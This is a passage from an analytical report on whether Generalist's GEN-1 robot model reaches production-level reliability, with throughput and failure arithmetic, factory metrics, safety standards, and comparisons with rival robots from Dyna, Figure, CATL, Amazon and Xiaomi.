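good boxes an hour. GEN-0, with a success rate of 81% and a time of 34 seconds, would produce about 86. GEN-1, at 99% and 12.1 seconds, would produce about 295, or 3.4 times as many. The same calculation for phones gives about 51 an hour for GEN-0 and 230 for GEN-1, a 4.5-fold gain. The gain is larger for phones because GEN-0 failed more often at packing them.

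These totals assume that the success rates and times come from the same runs, which Generalist does not say. For GEN-0 they probably don't, because the 34 seconds comes from a published video and the 81% from a separate comparison of success rates. GEN-1 may also have worked more slowly in its reliability tests than in the timed clip. If it took 15 seconds per box with 99% success, it would produce 238 good boxes an hour, 2.8 times GEN-0's 86.

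The calculation also assumes that a failed attempt takes no longer than a successful one and needs no clearing up. Generalist does not document either point. The table uses illustrative figures to show how the totals change if each box needs ten seconds of handling, or if each failure adds a minute.

| What the hour includes | GEN-0, good boxes per hour | GEN-1, good boxes per hour | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
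| Folding only | 86 | 295 | 3.4-fold |
| Folding and 10 seconds of handling per box | 66 | 161 | 2.4-fold |
| Folding and 60 seconds lost per failure | 64 | 281 | 4.4-fold |
| Folding, handling and lost time | 53 | 157 | 3.0-fold |

Handling time reduces GEN-1's advantage because it takes up a larger share of its shorter cycle. Time lost to failures increases the advantage because GEN-0 fails 19 times as often. With both included, the gain happens to be threefold, but GEN-1 produces only 157 boxes an hour, a little over half the rate its folding time alone would suggest.

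## What "production-level" would require in a factory

Generalist writes that GEN-1 "crosses into production-level success rates", but it does not say where that level begins. It describes GEN-0's rates as "not production-ready". If that description covers GEN-0's best task, box folding at 81%, the company's threshold is between 81% and 99%. That range is wide, because a robot with an 81% success rate fails 19 times as often as one with a 99% success rate.

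Generalist also says that some tasks, which it does not name, would need higher success rates or speeds to be useful. A factory would set its own threshold for each station, depending on the line's pace, the product and the cost of a failure.

### How factories measure a station

A production line's takt time is the working time available divided by the number of items needed. A packing line with 450 working minutes in a shift and orders for 1,800 boxes has a takt time of 15 seconds. GEN-1 folds a box in 12.1 seconds, which leaves 2.9 seconds to put it aside and fetch the next sheet. Even if the robot kept to 15 seconds per box, stoppages could make it miss the target. If 1% of boxes fail and each failure stops the robot for two minutes, the stoppages add an average of 1.2 seconds per box. The robot would produce about 1,650 good boxes in the shift, 150 too few. It would have time to spare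 on a line with a takt time of 30 seconds.

Factories often measure quality by first-pass yield, which CertBetter's *ISO 22400* defines as the share of products that pass inspection the first time without rework. A box that a person has to refold counts towards the day's output but not towards first-pass yield. If the robot slips and corrects itself before inspection, the box still counts towards first-pass yield. GEN-1's 99% success rate is equivalent to a first-pass yield only if Generalist's definition of success matches the buyer's inspection.

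SEMI E10, a standard for chip-making equipment, defines availability as the probability that equipment will be "in a condition to perform its intended function when required" (quoted in Robinson, *What Do We Mean When We Refer to Tool Availability?*).

Overall equipment effectiveness (OEE) combines output, quality and availability. It is one of 34 performance indicators that ISO 22400 defines for manufacturing, according to Horst, in *A KPI Standard to Improve Process Performance*. OPC Foundation's *KPI Calculation* gives the formulas:

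$$\text{Availability} = \frac{\text{production time}}{\text{planned busy time}}$$

$$\text{Effectiveness} = \frac{\text{planned time per item} \times \text{items produced}}{\text{production time}}$$

$$\text{Quality rate} = \frac{\text{good items}}{\text{items produced}}$$

Overall equipment effectiveness (OEE) is the product of availability, performance and quality. Most of the terms cancel, so OEE equals the planned time per item times the number of good items, divided by the planned busy time.

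Suppose a factory plans on 12.1 seconds per box, but GEN-1 takes 15 seconds including handling, succeeds 99% of the time and stops for two minutes after each failure. Availability is then 93%, effectiveness 81% and the quality rate 99%, for an OEE of 74%. The failures lower the quality rate by one percentage point and availability by seven, because each stop wastes far more time than the spoiled box does.

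Generalist could not publish a single overall equipment effectiveness (OEE) figure for GEN-1, because the planned times used to calculate it usually come from the factory's own software, as the OPC Foundation notes, and machines do not usually count reworked items.

Another common measure is the mean time between interventions. *Practical Reliability Engineering for Semiconductor Equipment* (Weidman, 2009) lists both the mean time between failures and the mean time between assists or interrupts. Separating them is useful because an operator can clear a jam in a minute, but a broken motor may stop production for a day. The SEMI E10 standard also defines the mean number of cycles between failures, which would be 100 for a robot with a 99% success rate.

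The time between interventions depends partly on how long a robot is allowed to keep trying. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) tested robots that moved objects from one bin to another. When the robots had more time before an attempt counted as a failure, they went longer between failures or assists but moved fewer items per hour. A factory faces the same tradeoff when it decides how long a robot may keep trying to handle a box before calling someone.

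Buyers usually put such targets into an acceptance test, which the machine has to pass before they make the final payment. They may run it once at the supplier's premises and again after installation. For a robot loading sheet metal at a BMW plant, Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* lists three targets:

- a cycle of 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading
- all three parts correctly placed in more than 99% of cycles per shift
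- no human interventions during a shift

The last target is by far the hardest. A ten-hour shift contains about 428 such cycles. The accuracy target allows four bad ones, but the robot has to deal with them without help. To complete even half its shifts without an intervention, it could need help only about once in 620 cycles. To show with 95% confidence that interventions are at least eight hours apart on average, a robot would have to run for about 24 hours without one.

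### Failures per hour and per shift

At 12.1 seconds per attempt, GEN-1 can make about 298 attempts an hour. If 1% of them fail, that is one failure about every 20 minutes, or about 24 in an eight-hour shift. The figures in the table are for a robot that folds continuously.

| Success rate | Time per box | Average time between failures | Failures in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% (GEN-0) | 34 seconds | 3 minutes | 161 |
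| 99% (GEN-1) | 12.1 seconds | 20 minutes | 24 |
| 99.9% | 12.1 seconds | 3.4 hours | 2.4 |
| 99.96% | 12.1 seconds | 8.4 hours | About 1 |
| 99.99% | 12.1 seconds | 34 hours | 0.24 |

To fail only once per shift, GEN-1 would need a success rate of about 99.96%, which means cutting its failures by a factor of 24.

GEN-1 fails 19 times less often than GEN-0 per box, but only about seven times less often per hour, because it attempts nearly three times as many boxes in the same time. If handling added ten seconds to each box, GEN-1's failures would be further apart, at about one every 37 minutes, or 13 per shift.

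Small drops in the success rate would also be noticeable at this speed. Each percentage point the robot loses in moving from Generalist's offices to a factory adds three failures an hour.

These are counts of failed boxes, and not every failed box needs a person to step in. If the robot can tell that a box is bad and push it into a bin, someone can empty the bin once an hour. But if a crumpled sheet jams the gripper, the robot stops until someone comes. Generalist has not said how GEN-1 fails, so 24 failures a shift could require anywhere from almost no interventions to 24.

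### How many robots one person can look after

If a person has to spend two minutes clearing every failure while the robot stands still, a GEN-1 robot would run for about 20 minutes between stops and take up 9% of the attendant's time. One attendant could in theory look after 11 robots, but two will sometimes fail at once and one will have to wait.

A standard queueing model can estimate the waiting time. The table assumes that failures happen at random and that the time to clear them varies around an average of two minutes. It leaves out the time for handling boxes.

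| Robots per attendant | Attendant's time spent on failures | Time each robot spends working | Good boxes per hour, all robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GEN-0 | 40% | 60% | 51 |
| 2 GEN-0 | 69% | 52% | 88 |
| 1 GEN-1 | 9% | 91% | 268 |
| 5 GEN-1 | 43% | 87% | 1,286 |
| 10 GEN-1 | 78% | 79% | 2,321 |

With five GEN-1 robots, the attendant would have more than half the shift for restocking cardboard and other work. Ten robots would produce 80% more boxes than five, but the attendant would get a call about every two and a half minutes.

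We can also work out how much human help goes into each good box. If the success rate is $p$ and each failure takes $h$ seconds of a person's time, each good box costs

$$\frac{h\,(1-p)}{p}$$

seconds of help. With $h$ at 120 seconds, this is 28 seconds for GEN-0 and 1.2 seconds for GEN-1. If a person could fold the box in 20 seconds, GEN-0 would use up more labour than it saved, while GEN-1 would save 94% of it. The break-even success rate is $h/(h+20)$, or about 86%, which lies between the two models.

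This is a good argument for calling GEN-1's rate "production-level" and GEN-0's not. The launch announcement for PhAIL similarly says that someone who buys a robot that needs help every few minutes has "just added a babysitter". The best model in PhAIL's test needed help about every four minutes, a little less often than GEN-0 would at folding boxes.

However, two minutes per failure may be too low an estimate. Ando warns that robot trials can hide human labour, such as an engineer who repeatedly restarts the machine, and recommends measuring how much effort it takes people to work out what went wrong. If noticing the failure, walking over and understanding it took another three minutes, each GEN-1 robot would need 20% of an attendant's time. One attendant could then handle at most five robots, even if no two ever failed at once.

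Failures may also cluster. Suppose a robot folds ordinary cardboard perfectly but fails on half of all damp sheets, and 2% of sheets are damp. Its average success rate is 99%, but if all the damp sheets arrived on one pallet, it would fail on about half the boxes until someone removed the pallet, which is too often for the attendant to keep up with even one such robot, let alone five.

### Ten steps in a row

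A 99% success rate looks much worse when robots depend on one another. If an item has to pass through ten independent steps, each with a 99% success rate, the share that gets through without a failure is

$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$$

If a production line had ten steps and each independently succeeded 99% of the time, about one item in ten would need attention somewhere along the line. For 99% of items to get through without needing attention, each step would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

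Stops also spread along the line. Suppose ten stations each handle an item every 12.1 seconds, with no space between them to store partly finished work, so a failure at one stops them all. If each station succeeded on 99% of items, the line would run for about two minutes between stops. If each stop lasted two minutes, the line would stand still for about half the shift. At 99.9%, it would run for about 20 minutes between stops, or 91% of the time.

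Storing a few items between stations lets the other stations keep working when one stops briefly. This is a normal way to deal with unreliable machines, but it takes up floor space and ties up stock. A single robot folding boxes at its own bench doesn't need this buffer, so a buyer could reasonably accept 99% reliability there but reject it for a station on a tightly linked line.

### What a failure costs

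The success rate a buyer needs also depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose the buyer is willing to lose five cents per item to failures. The highest acceptable failure rate is then five cents divided by the cost of one failure. The costs in this table are illustrative.

| Result of a failure | Cost | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| An attendant paid $30 an hour spends two minutes on it | $1 | 95% |
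| The attendant's time, plus $4 of ruined material | $5 | 99% |
| A customer receives a faulty item and returns it | $50 | 99.9% |
| The robot breaks a phone | $500 | 99.99% |

GEN-1 could be good enough for packing phones if its failures left a phone beside its case, but far from good enough if they cracked the glass.

Detecting a failure moves it to a different row of the table. Suppose the robot fails ten times in 1,000 attempts, and a camera or scale after it catches nine of the ten bad boxes. Only one bad box reaches customers, so about 99.9% of the goods leaving the station are correct. The robot is no more reliable, though, and someone still has to deal with the other nine boxes. Inspection also costs money and takes time, and some faults, such as an unlatched vacuum part, are hard to see from outside.

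It also matters whether anyone can undo a failure. An attendant can refold a box that the robot left half-open but can't repair a torn flap. a16z's *The physical AI deployment gap* argues that learned systems will never eliminate failures in open-ended settings, so developers should aim to make them "recoverable, detectable, and bounded". It recommends robots that ask for help in unfamiliar situations, and pre-programmed fallbacks for awkward cases.

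### Whether 99% is enough

People who sell or invest in robots disagree about the threshold. Generalist says that GEN-1 makes a broad range of applications commercially viable. Union Square Ventures (USV), a venture capital firm, says in its *Generalist* that 99% success at higher speed is "sufficient to power deployments" and that the key measure is "reliability at speed". Both have a financial interest in this view. Sacra's company profile, *Generalist*, lists USV among the investors in Generalist's $400 million funding round of June 2026.

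Others argue more broadly that a useful robot can rely on people. ITPro's *Will autonomous robotics leap forward in 2026?* quotes an interviewee, Miller, who doubts that running for long periods without assistance is "a worthwhile goal in most cases" and points to mobile robots that already pay for themselves even though people load and unload them. Brightpick's *How Reliable Is Robotic Picking in Real Warehouse Operations?* argues for judging the whole system, including automatic fallbacks and human support. The company sells warehouse robots that work this way. According to Stevens (2026), in *Data centers to factory floors*, Walden Robotics builds factory robots that request help when they need it.

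The stricter view comes partly from Nomagic, which sells warehouse picking robots and is a competitor of sorts to Generalist. Its chief executive, Kacper Nowicki, told Fortune (2026) that 99.9% reliability is "the cost of being allowed in the building". Gonzalez makes the same case in *The 99.9% Chasm*, published on Nomagic's website. A robot that picks 600 items an hour and fails on 5% of them causes 30 failures an hour, so a person has to keep clearing up after it. Gonzalez concludes that specialists who spend years removing failures will beat companies with broader ambitions. This conclusion favors Nomagic, which is a specialist, over Generalist.

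Gonzalez's arithmetic is sound for 95% but less informative about 99%, at which the same robot would fail six times an hour. His ideal of a warehouse running for 16 hours without human intervention would also require a success rate above 99.9%. At 99.9%, the robot would fail about ten times in the 9,600 picks it attempted over those hours, so it would need roughly 99.99%, or a way to handle nearly all its failures itself.

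a16z, another venture capital firm, says that manufacturing typically requires reliability above 99.9%, though it gives no source for the figure. The firm is not simply sceptical of learned robots. It expects the gap between research and factories to close, and calls for new software and services to help close it, which are natural investments for a venture capital firm.

Some of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Fortune reports that Nomagic surrounds its AI model with older, conventional software that catches errors and enforces safety, and Nowicki's 99.9% is for this combination. Brightpick's "100% operational success" includes help from people, and any robot can reach 100% if people complete the tasks it fails. Generalist's 99% is the share of attempts that succeeded. If additional software let GEN-1 resolve nine in ten failures without help, it would need a person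 once in 1,000 boxes instead of once in 100. That would be close to Nomagic's standard, with the same success rate at the first attempt.

Raising the success rate from 99% to 99.9% saves little labour. If each failure takes two minutes of human help, the human time per good box falls from 1.2 seconds to 0.12. The case for 99.9% is therefore strongest where failures stop other machines, damage valuable goods or go unnoticed. For a stand-alone bench that folds cheap boxes and rejects its own bad ones, 99% looks good enough if the robot maintains that rate on the buyer's cardboard.

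Barry, Generalist's chief technology officer, was more cautious than the company had been in its announcement. He told Automated that there were "starting to be glimpses" of commercial viability and added that "99% is not 99.99%". He said some partners were getting excited about how close they could be to deploying the robots on their tasks, which suggests that those partners had not yet deployed them in April 2026.

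### Epoch AI's path from research to production

Rivière and Denain, who have less of a commercial interest, sort robot tasks into five stages in their survey for Epoch AI. They published it in February 2026, two months before GEN-1.

| Stage | What it requires | Example from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC |
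| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the required skills with reasonable reliability in controlled settings | Folding basic laundry |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the work in the real world, in a limited area or role | Delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots are in commercial use, have proven economic value and meet safety and quality thresholds | Picking items of varying weight and fragility |

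Based on the evidence Generalist published in April, GEN-1's tasks fit the survey's third stage, at which a company could start to consider real-world deployment. Generalist had shown high success rates in its own offices, but the last stage also requires proven economic value and commercial use. A robot can therefore have "production-level success rates" without ever having worked in production.

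Warehouse picking is the survey's closest example to GEN-1's kind of work. Rivière and Denain estimate that it is over 99% reliable, "possibly 99.9%", based on interviews with roboticists rather than counts of failures. This partly supports Generalist, since companies evidently use robots with success rates not far above 99%. But a 1% failure rate is ten times a 0.1% failure rate, so the estimate is too broad to show whether 99% is enough or 99.9% is necessary.

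Picking is also more forgiving than many factory jobs. The robot mostly moves one item at a time, the warehouse can arrange the space around it, and the robot can call a person in the rare cases it cannot handle. A robot that drops a book can usually pick it up again, but one that crushes the last flap while folding a box has wasted the whole box.

Rivière and Denain think the main bottleneck to deployment is transfer (a robot's ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining) rather than speed. Robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, but a robot can work 20 hours a day, so it could match a person's output over an eight-hour shift at 40% of the person's pace. The longer hours help at a stand-alone bench, but not on a line where each station has to meet the takt time.

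### When improvisation becomes a risk

GEN-1 can recover from mishaps in ways nobody trained it to, and some investors treat this as its main attraction. The early investor boldstart titled its post on the company *GeneralistAI — When Robots Start to Improvise*. Barry compared GEN-1's recoveries to the way people often miss when they reach for something but nearly always finish the job because they try again.

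Generalist says that improvisation is "at times a liability". Its examples are shaking a bag to settle an object inside it, reorganising misplaced items and reaching for something that is falling. Each could help or do harm, depending on the factory. Shaking is fine for a bag of plastic clips but not for glass vials. A robot that tidies up a stray part may put a rejected part back among the good ones. Catching a falling box prevents a mess, but the sudden movement could hit an attendant reaching for the same box.

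Improvisation also makes a process harder to approve. A manufacturer that has tested one way of inserting a part knows what forces it puts on that part. If the robot finds a new way on its 5,000th attempt, the part may end up in the right place but have been handled in a way nobody tested. This hardly matters for cheap packaging, but a maker of medical devices may have to show that workers and machines followed the approved procedure every time.

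A factory can forbid certain movements, but this may lower the robot's success rate. Suppose a robot slips in 20 of every 100 attempts and recovers from 19 of those slips, so that it succeeds 99% of the time. If the restrictions blocked a quarter of its recoveries, its success rate would fall to about 94%. Generalist's measured 99% may therefore not apply to a GEN-1 whose movements are tightly restricted. Generalist says it aims to improve how it steers its models towards the behaviour users want, but it has published no success rates under such restrictions.

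### What safety standards require

The main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation. It requires the company that installs a robot to assess and reduce the hazards at that site. Typical measures are fences, emergency stops, limits on speed and position, and sensors that stop the arm when someone comes too close. ISO/TS 15066, which covers robots that share a workspace with people, gives limits on the force and pressure of contact with different parts of the body. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 incorporates this guidance.

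None of these rules sets a minimum success rate. A robot's success rate doesn't determine whether it is safe, and even one that succeeds 99.99% of the time can be dangerous. Ando therefore proposes making safety a pass-or-fail requirement that no level of task success can offset.

Safety rules could lower GEN-1's throughput in a factory. Generalist does not say whether its fast box folding stayed within the speed and force limits for working beside people. An arm moving 2.8 times as fast has nearly eight times the kinetic energy, so a site with people nearby might have to slow the robot down, and each box would then take more than 12.1 seconds. Putting the robot behind a fence would let it keep its speed, but at 24 failures a shift, it would lose time stopping and restarting whenever an attendant came in to clear one.

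According to a16z, the standards also assume a programmed robot whose movements engineers can analyse in advance, and have no clear provisions for one whose behaviour comes from training data. Nobody can formally verify a network with billions of parameters, and testing can reveal dangerous behaviour but can't rule it out.

One solution is to keep safety separate from the network. In *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, Ando recommends treating each of the network's outputs as a proposal that other software checks against the site's rules. The robot's own controller then enforces limits on force and speed and has final authority to stop the robot. This lets the installer assess the limits without predicting every movement the network might make.

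Such limits cannot prevent every kind of harm. A gentle, slow movement can still be dangerous if the robot is holding a blade, and a force sensor can't detect that the robot has packed a damaged battery. Ando notes that existing standards do not by themselves resolve hazards that depend on what an object is or what an instruction means. They also don't specify how to show that a robot is still safe after a change to its model. Because Generalist updates GEN-1 often, a factory would have to keep using one approved version or repeat some of its safety checks with each update.

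## How GEN-1 compares with other robots' long runs and deployments

When it announced GEN-1, Generalist said it believed this to be the first general-purpose AI model to master simple physical tasks. On its home page, the company states this as fact. But at least two other companies had reported success rates of 99% or more before April 2026. Dyna Robotics did so for folding napkins, and the Chinese battery maker CATL for plugging in connectors at a factory. Whether GEN-1 was first therefore depends on what "general-purpose" and "mastery" require beyond a high success rate.

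### A day of folding napkins

Dyna, a Californian start-up, announced its model DYNA-1 at the end of April 2025, 11 months before GEN-1. *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025) reports that a pair of robots took cloth napkins from a stack, folded each one four times and placed it in a bin. They folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a 99.4% success rate and at 60% of human speed. Robotics and Automation News (2025) gave a lower count of over 700 napkins in 24 hours.

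At 850 napkins a day, each one took about 102 seconds. That time covers the full cycle, including fetching the napkin and putting it away, whereas GEN-1's 12.1 seconds per box covers only the folding. If the robots worked at 60% of human speed, a person would need about 61 seconds per napkin, which seems slow for four folds. Dyna may have required a very neat finish, or compared the robots with a person's average output over a shift with breaks.

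Dyna's 99.4% success rate over 850 napkins means about five failures, which supports a true success rate of at least 98.8% at 95% confidence. That is slightly better than the 98.5% that GEN-1's 200 boxes support. Dyna's robots failed about once every five hours, while GEN-1 would fail about once every 20 minutes if it folded boxes continuously at 99%. Most of that difference is because GEN-1 folds more items per hour, since the failure rates per item are 0.6% for Dyna and 1% for GEN-1. Like Generalist, Dyna ran its own test and decided what counted as a good fold.

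Dyna made a very similar claim to be first. In its release, carried by RoboticsTomorrow (2025), co-founder York Yang called DYNA-1 the first model of its kind to deliver high-quality results "at speeds that enable commercial viability".

Dyna has since deployed its robots in hotels, laundries and other service businesses, where they run for up to 16 hours a day, according to heise online. If a robot station kept up its laboratory pace of 60% of human speed, it would do about 9.6 hours of a person's work in 16 hours, so it could replace a full shift. Another claim attributed to Dyna, that its robots folded more than 200,000 towels at a laundry and 99% passed quality checks, is hard to trace to a first-hand account. It should carry little weight until Dyna or the laundry explains who inspected the towels and how often people helped the robots.

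### Two hundred hours of sorting packages

In May 2026 Figure, another Californian company, livestreamed several of its humanoid robots sorting small packages. The demonstration was planned for eight hours but ran for more than 200. *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* (Jungco, 2026) reported almost 50,000 packages after nearly 40 hours, and *Figure AI's F.03 Humanoids Cross 200 Hours of Nonstop Package Sorting* (Noqta, 2026) reported about 249,560 after 200 hours. Both counts work out to one package every 2.9 seconds, so the robots kept a steady pace for over a week.

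The livestream has one advantage over Generalist's videos, which is that Figure announced the run before anyone knew how it would end, so the company could not pick the best stretch afterwards. However, three robots took turns, so each worked for about 67 hours in total if they shared the work equally and only one sorted at a time.

Figure reported no hardware failures during the 200 hours, but this does not give a success rate, because a working robot can still put a package down with its barcode facing the wrong way. Goargula AI News (2026), summarising a Business Insider article, mentions pauses and occasional errors without counting them. Rivière and Denain note that Figure claimed 95% accuracy in an earlier hour-long video of one of its robots doing similar work. At that accuracy, the robots in the livestream would have mishandled about 12,500 packages. The run could still have continued,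 because a badly placed package moves away along the belt, whereas a badly folded box is more likely to stay in front of the robot until someone removes it.

Figure also raced one of its robots against an intern for ten hours. The intern won by a few hundred packages, according to Particle.news' *Figure AI Says F.03 Humanoids Completed 200‑Hour Sorting Run*. The robots took 2.6 to 2.83 seconds per package, or roughly 13,000 in ten hours, so the intern won by a few percent, though an experienced sorter might have won by more.

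Figure held the livestream at its headquarters in San Jose. Ayanna Howard, dean of engineering at Ohio State University, said the robots were still far from being fully autonomous workers in a logistics centre.

### Figure's robots in unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure published results from a much less controlled setting: 30 homes where its robots had received no training. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots completed 56% of the trials. Figure counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task.

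The robots had practised these tasks elsewhere, so the trials measured how well their skills transferred to new rooms and objects. Generalist has published no comparable test of GEN-1, so GEN-1's 99% and Figure's 56% measure different things. GEN-1 would probably score lower in 30 strangers' homes, and Figure's robots higher if they made the same bed every day.

Figure's newest announcements are about scale. In November 2026 its chief executive, Brett Adcock, told employees that the company had built its 1,000th Figure 03 robot, for 90% less than the previous model. Koetsier's summary in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* (2026) includes no success rate or time between interventions for those robots.

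### Laboratory runs, pilots and paid deployments

A laboratory run is the best way to measure what a robot can do in a known setting, because the developer can count every attempt and keep the conditions steady. But the developer also chooses the objects, the lighting and when to start, and its engineers are nearby if something goes wrong.

In a pilot, the robot works with the customer's parts at the customer's pace. This exposes problems that nobody thought to test, such as a poor network connection or a pallet in the wrong place. But a pilot usually covers only one station, and both companies want it to succeed, so the robot may get far more attention than it would in ordinary use.

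A customer who keeps paying for a robot presumably thinks it is worth the price and the help it needs. A laboratory run or a free pilot can't show that. But payment is poor evidence of autonomy, because customers may willingly buy a robot that relies on people. For instance, the robot maker 1X takes orders for a $20,000 home robot whose owners can book a remote expert to supervise difficult chores.

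A 90% success rate in a working factory can therefore be better evidence that a robot is useful than a 99% rate in a laboratory, even though it is weaker evidence that the robot is reliable. Epoch AI makes the same distinction in its stages, which separate laboratory validation from pilots and production.

### Robots in factories and warehouses

BMW's pilot with Figure shows that a large production total can reveal little about reliability. BMW says that Figure's earlier robot, Figure 02, moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 operating hours in 2025, helping to build over 30,000 cars. BMW also added safety barriers and partitions and improved the plant's 5G coverage.

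The robot loaded three parts at a time, so 90,000 parts is about 30,000 loads, or one for each car. Over 1,250 hours, that is one load every 150 seconds, compared with Figure's target of 84 seconds. The robot may have been waiting for the line most of that time, or it may have stopped often. The totals are not enough to tell which, and they don't include how many parts it misplaced or how often someone stepped in.

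CATL's claim is closer to Generalist's. The company uses humanoid robots in a factory to insert connectors into battery packs, and says they are 99% reliable and as fast as people. Rivière and Denain consider this notable because the connectors hang on flexible cables that twist and sag, which makes them hard for robots to handle. They published their survey in February 2026, so CATL's claim predates GEN-1. However, CATL is describing its own robots, and the survey doesn't give the number of attempts or the length of the run.

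Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robotic arm, picks items from storage pods and stows them in compartments. It can handle bags of sweets, books and bottles at close to human speed, and it calls a person when it cannot handle an item. Rivière and Denain estimate a success rate of over 99% for warehouse robots of this kind, but they give no rate for Vulcan. Vulcan works in an area without people and can move only a short way in each direction. Amazon built it for one kind of job, so it is a better precedent for GEN-1's reliability than for its generality.

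Xiaomi, the Chinese phone and car maker, reported a lower success rate under a stricter condition. In a March 2026 trial at its car plant, its robots succeeded 90.2% of the time while keeping to a takt time of 76 seconds. They failed about once every 13 minutes, compared with once every 20 minutes for GEN-1 folding boxes. The two robots would therefore need help at more similar intervals than their success rates suggest, although Xiaomi's would complete far fewer cycles between failures. The 90.2% figure is easier to believe because Xiaomi had little reason to invent such an unflattering result.

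The table compares these results with GEN-1's box folding. In nearly every row, the figures come from the company that built or runs the robot.

| Robot and task | Setting | Amount of work | Success rate | Speed | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-1, folding boxes | Laboratory | Over 200 in a row | 99% | 12.1 seconds per fold, without handling | Generalist |
| DYNA-1, folding napkins | Laboratory | Over 850 in 24 hours | 99.4% | 60% of human speed | Dyna |
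| Figure 03, sorting packages | Company headquarters | About 250,000 in 200 hours | Not published | A few percent slower than an intern | Figure |
| Figure, household tasks | 30 unfamiliar homes | Number of trials not given | 56% | Not given | Figure |
| Figure 02, loading metal parts | Pilot at BMW | Over 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours | Not published | One load per 150 seconds, on average | BMW |
| CATL's robots, inserting connectors | Factory | Not given | 99% | Human speed | CATL |
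| Amazon's Vulcan, picking and stowing | Warehouse | Not given | Not published | Close to human speed | Rivière and Denain |
| Xiaomi's robots, car-plant trial | Company's own factory | Not given | 90.2% | 76-second takt time | Xiaomi |

### How much data the rivals needed

Generalist writes that earlier general models with success rates above 90% "depended on enormous teleoperation datasets", whereas GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each task. On this view, GEN-1 is new because it reached 99% with so little robot data, not because it was the first reliable model.

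This comparison is uneven, however, because a rival's teleoperation dataset may cover its whole training, while GEN-1's hour of robot data covers only the last stage. The equivalent total for GEN-1 is more than half a million hours of human recordings plus the hour on the robot. Generalist can fairly say that its data was cheaper per hour, but not that GEN-1 needed little data overall.

The argument is also hard to check against particular rivals. Generalist names no model in the sentence, and the published accounts of DYNA-1's napkin run, CATL's connectors and Xiaomi's trial do not give the hours of teleoperation used. Physical Intelligence has disclosed more. According to Rivière and Denain, it used less than nine hours of task data each for most of a set of difficult tasks that included unlocking a door with a key, and its robots succeeded about 52% of the time. Nine hours is more than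 GEN-1's one hour, but it is not an enormous amount. The tasks were also much harder than folding a box, so the lower success rate does not show that GEN-1 learns more efficiently. With π\*0.6, the company reached about 90% on boxes after 1,920 practice attempts. This fits Generalist's description of high success rates as costly, though much of that cost was for practice.

Dyna's chief executive, Lindon Gao, told The Robot Report that when a Dyna robot enters a new environment, it "simply works out of the box, with no additional data". His claim is about a task the robot already knows, whereas GEN-1 uses an hour of data to learn a new task on a new robot. Dyna's claim would matter more to a laundry chain that wants towels folded at 50 sites, and Generalist's would matter more to a manufacturer with 50 different packing jobs. Neither company has published success rates across many customer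 sites.

Generalist is also no longer unusual in relying on human recordings. In August 2026, Dyna launched DYNA-2, which it had trained on more than a million hours of first-person video, about twice GEN-1's total. More pretraining raised DYNA-2's success rate on precise manufacturing tasks from 20% to between 80% and 90%, according to the launch summary in Simplify's *Dyna Robotics*.

Figure collects even more. Adcock said that its data platform, Index, takes in 81 minutes of training data every second. At that rate, Figure would gather half a million hours in a little over four days. Koetsier also reports that 210,000 people upload videos each week, which makes the rate more plausible, since each person would need to upload just under four hours a week. An hour of ordinary video is probably less useful to a robot than an hour from Generalist's devices, which record a gripper's movements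 as well as video. But if Generalist had the most human data in April, it no longer did by November.

These later results support Generalist's basic method. In Figure's home trials, an otherwise identical model without pretraining on the human recordings succeeded 9% of the time, 47 percentage points less than the pretrained model. Pretraining had added 45 points to GEN-0's average on boxes, phones and vacuums. Two companies have now found large gains from recordings of people, though the tasks and settings were very different and the closeness of the two numbers is a coincidence.

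### Whether GEN-1 was first

Other robot developers had reported similar success rates before GEN-1. DYNA-1 had reached 99.4% almost a year earlier, in a run that lasted a full day, and CATL had claimed 99% at human speed in a working factory.

Generalist has a better case on breadth. DYNA-1's published 99.4% is for napkins, and CATL's 99% is for connectors. GEN-1 reached 99% on three quite different jobs, all starting from the same pretrained model. No earlier system described here has comparable figures for such varied jobs. Rivière and Denain also found that the robots in commercial use before GEN-1 mostly did simpler tasks for which purpose-built systems already worked well.

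The term "general-purpose" needs qualifying because Generalist trained GEN-1 further for each task, so the robot that folded boxes ran a specialized version of a general model. Dyna could describe DYNA-1 the same way, since its robots also fold laundry and package textiles. The difference is that Generalist published success rates for three tasks and Dyna for one.

Mastery, as Generalist defines it, also requires speed and improvisation. GEN-1 has a strong claim to speed compared with earlier robot models, but there is no published comparison of its speed with people's, as there is for DYNA-1 and CATL's robots. Nobody has published a measurement of improvisation for any of these systems. A rival could dispute the whole claim by weighting the three qualities differently. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that GEN-1 was probably the first robot foundation model with published success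 rates of 99% on several dissimilar handling tasks, each learned from about an hour of robot data.

### GEN-1 outside Generalist's offices

Generalist has not named the early-access partners who could use GEN-1 from April. In June, the investor USV wrote that the company was "working closely with select early adopters", but did not name them either. Universal Robots and Elite Robots, which make robot arms, have both publicised their work with Generalist, but neither has said it uses GEN-1 in its own production.

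According to investment research by Sacra, Generalist picks a job with the customer, recreates it on its own premises with the customer's parts and definition of success, adapts the model, and checks the results before anything goes into production. This is a sensible process, and it would answer several questions that the April announcement left open, at least for that customer. Sacra says Generalist's customers are mostly manufacturers and logistics companies, and thinks they probably pay through pilot fees and deployment contracts. It names none of them and gives no revenue, number of installed robots or success rate at a customer's site.

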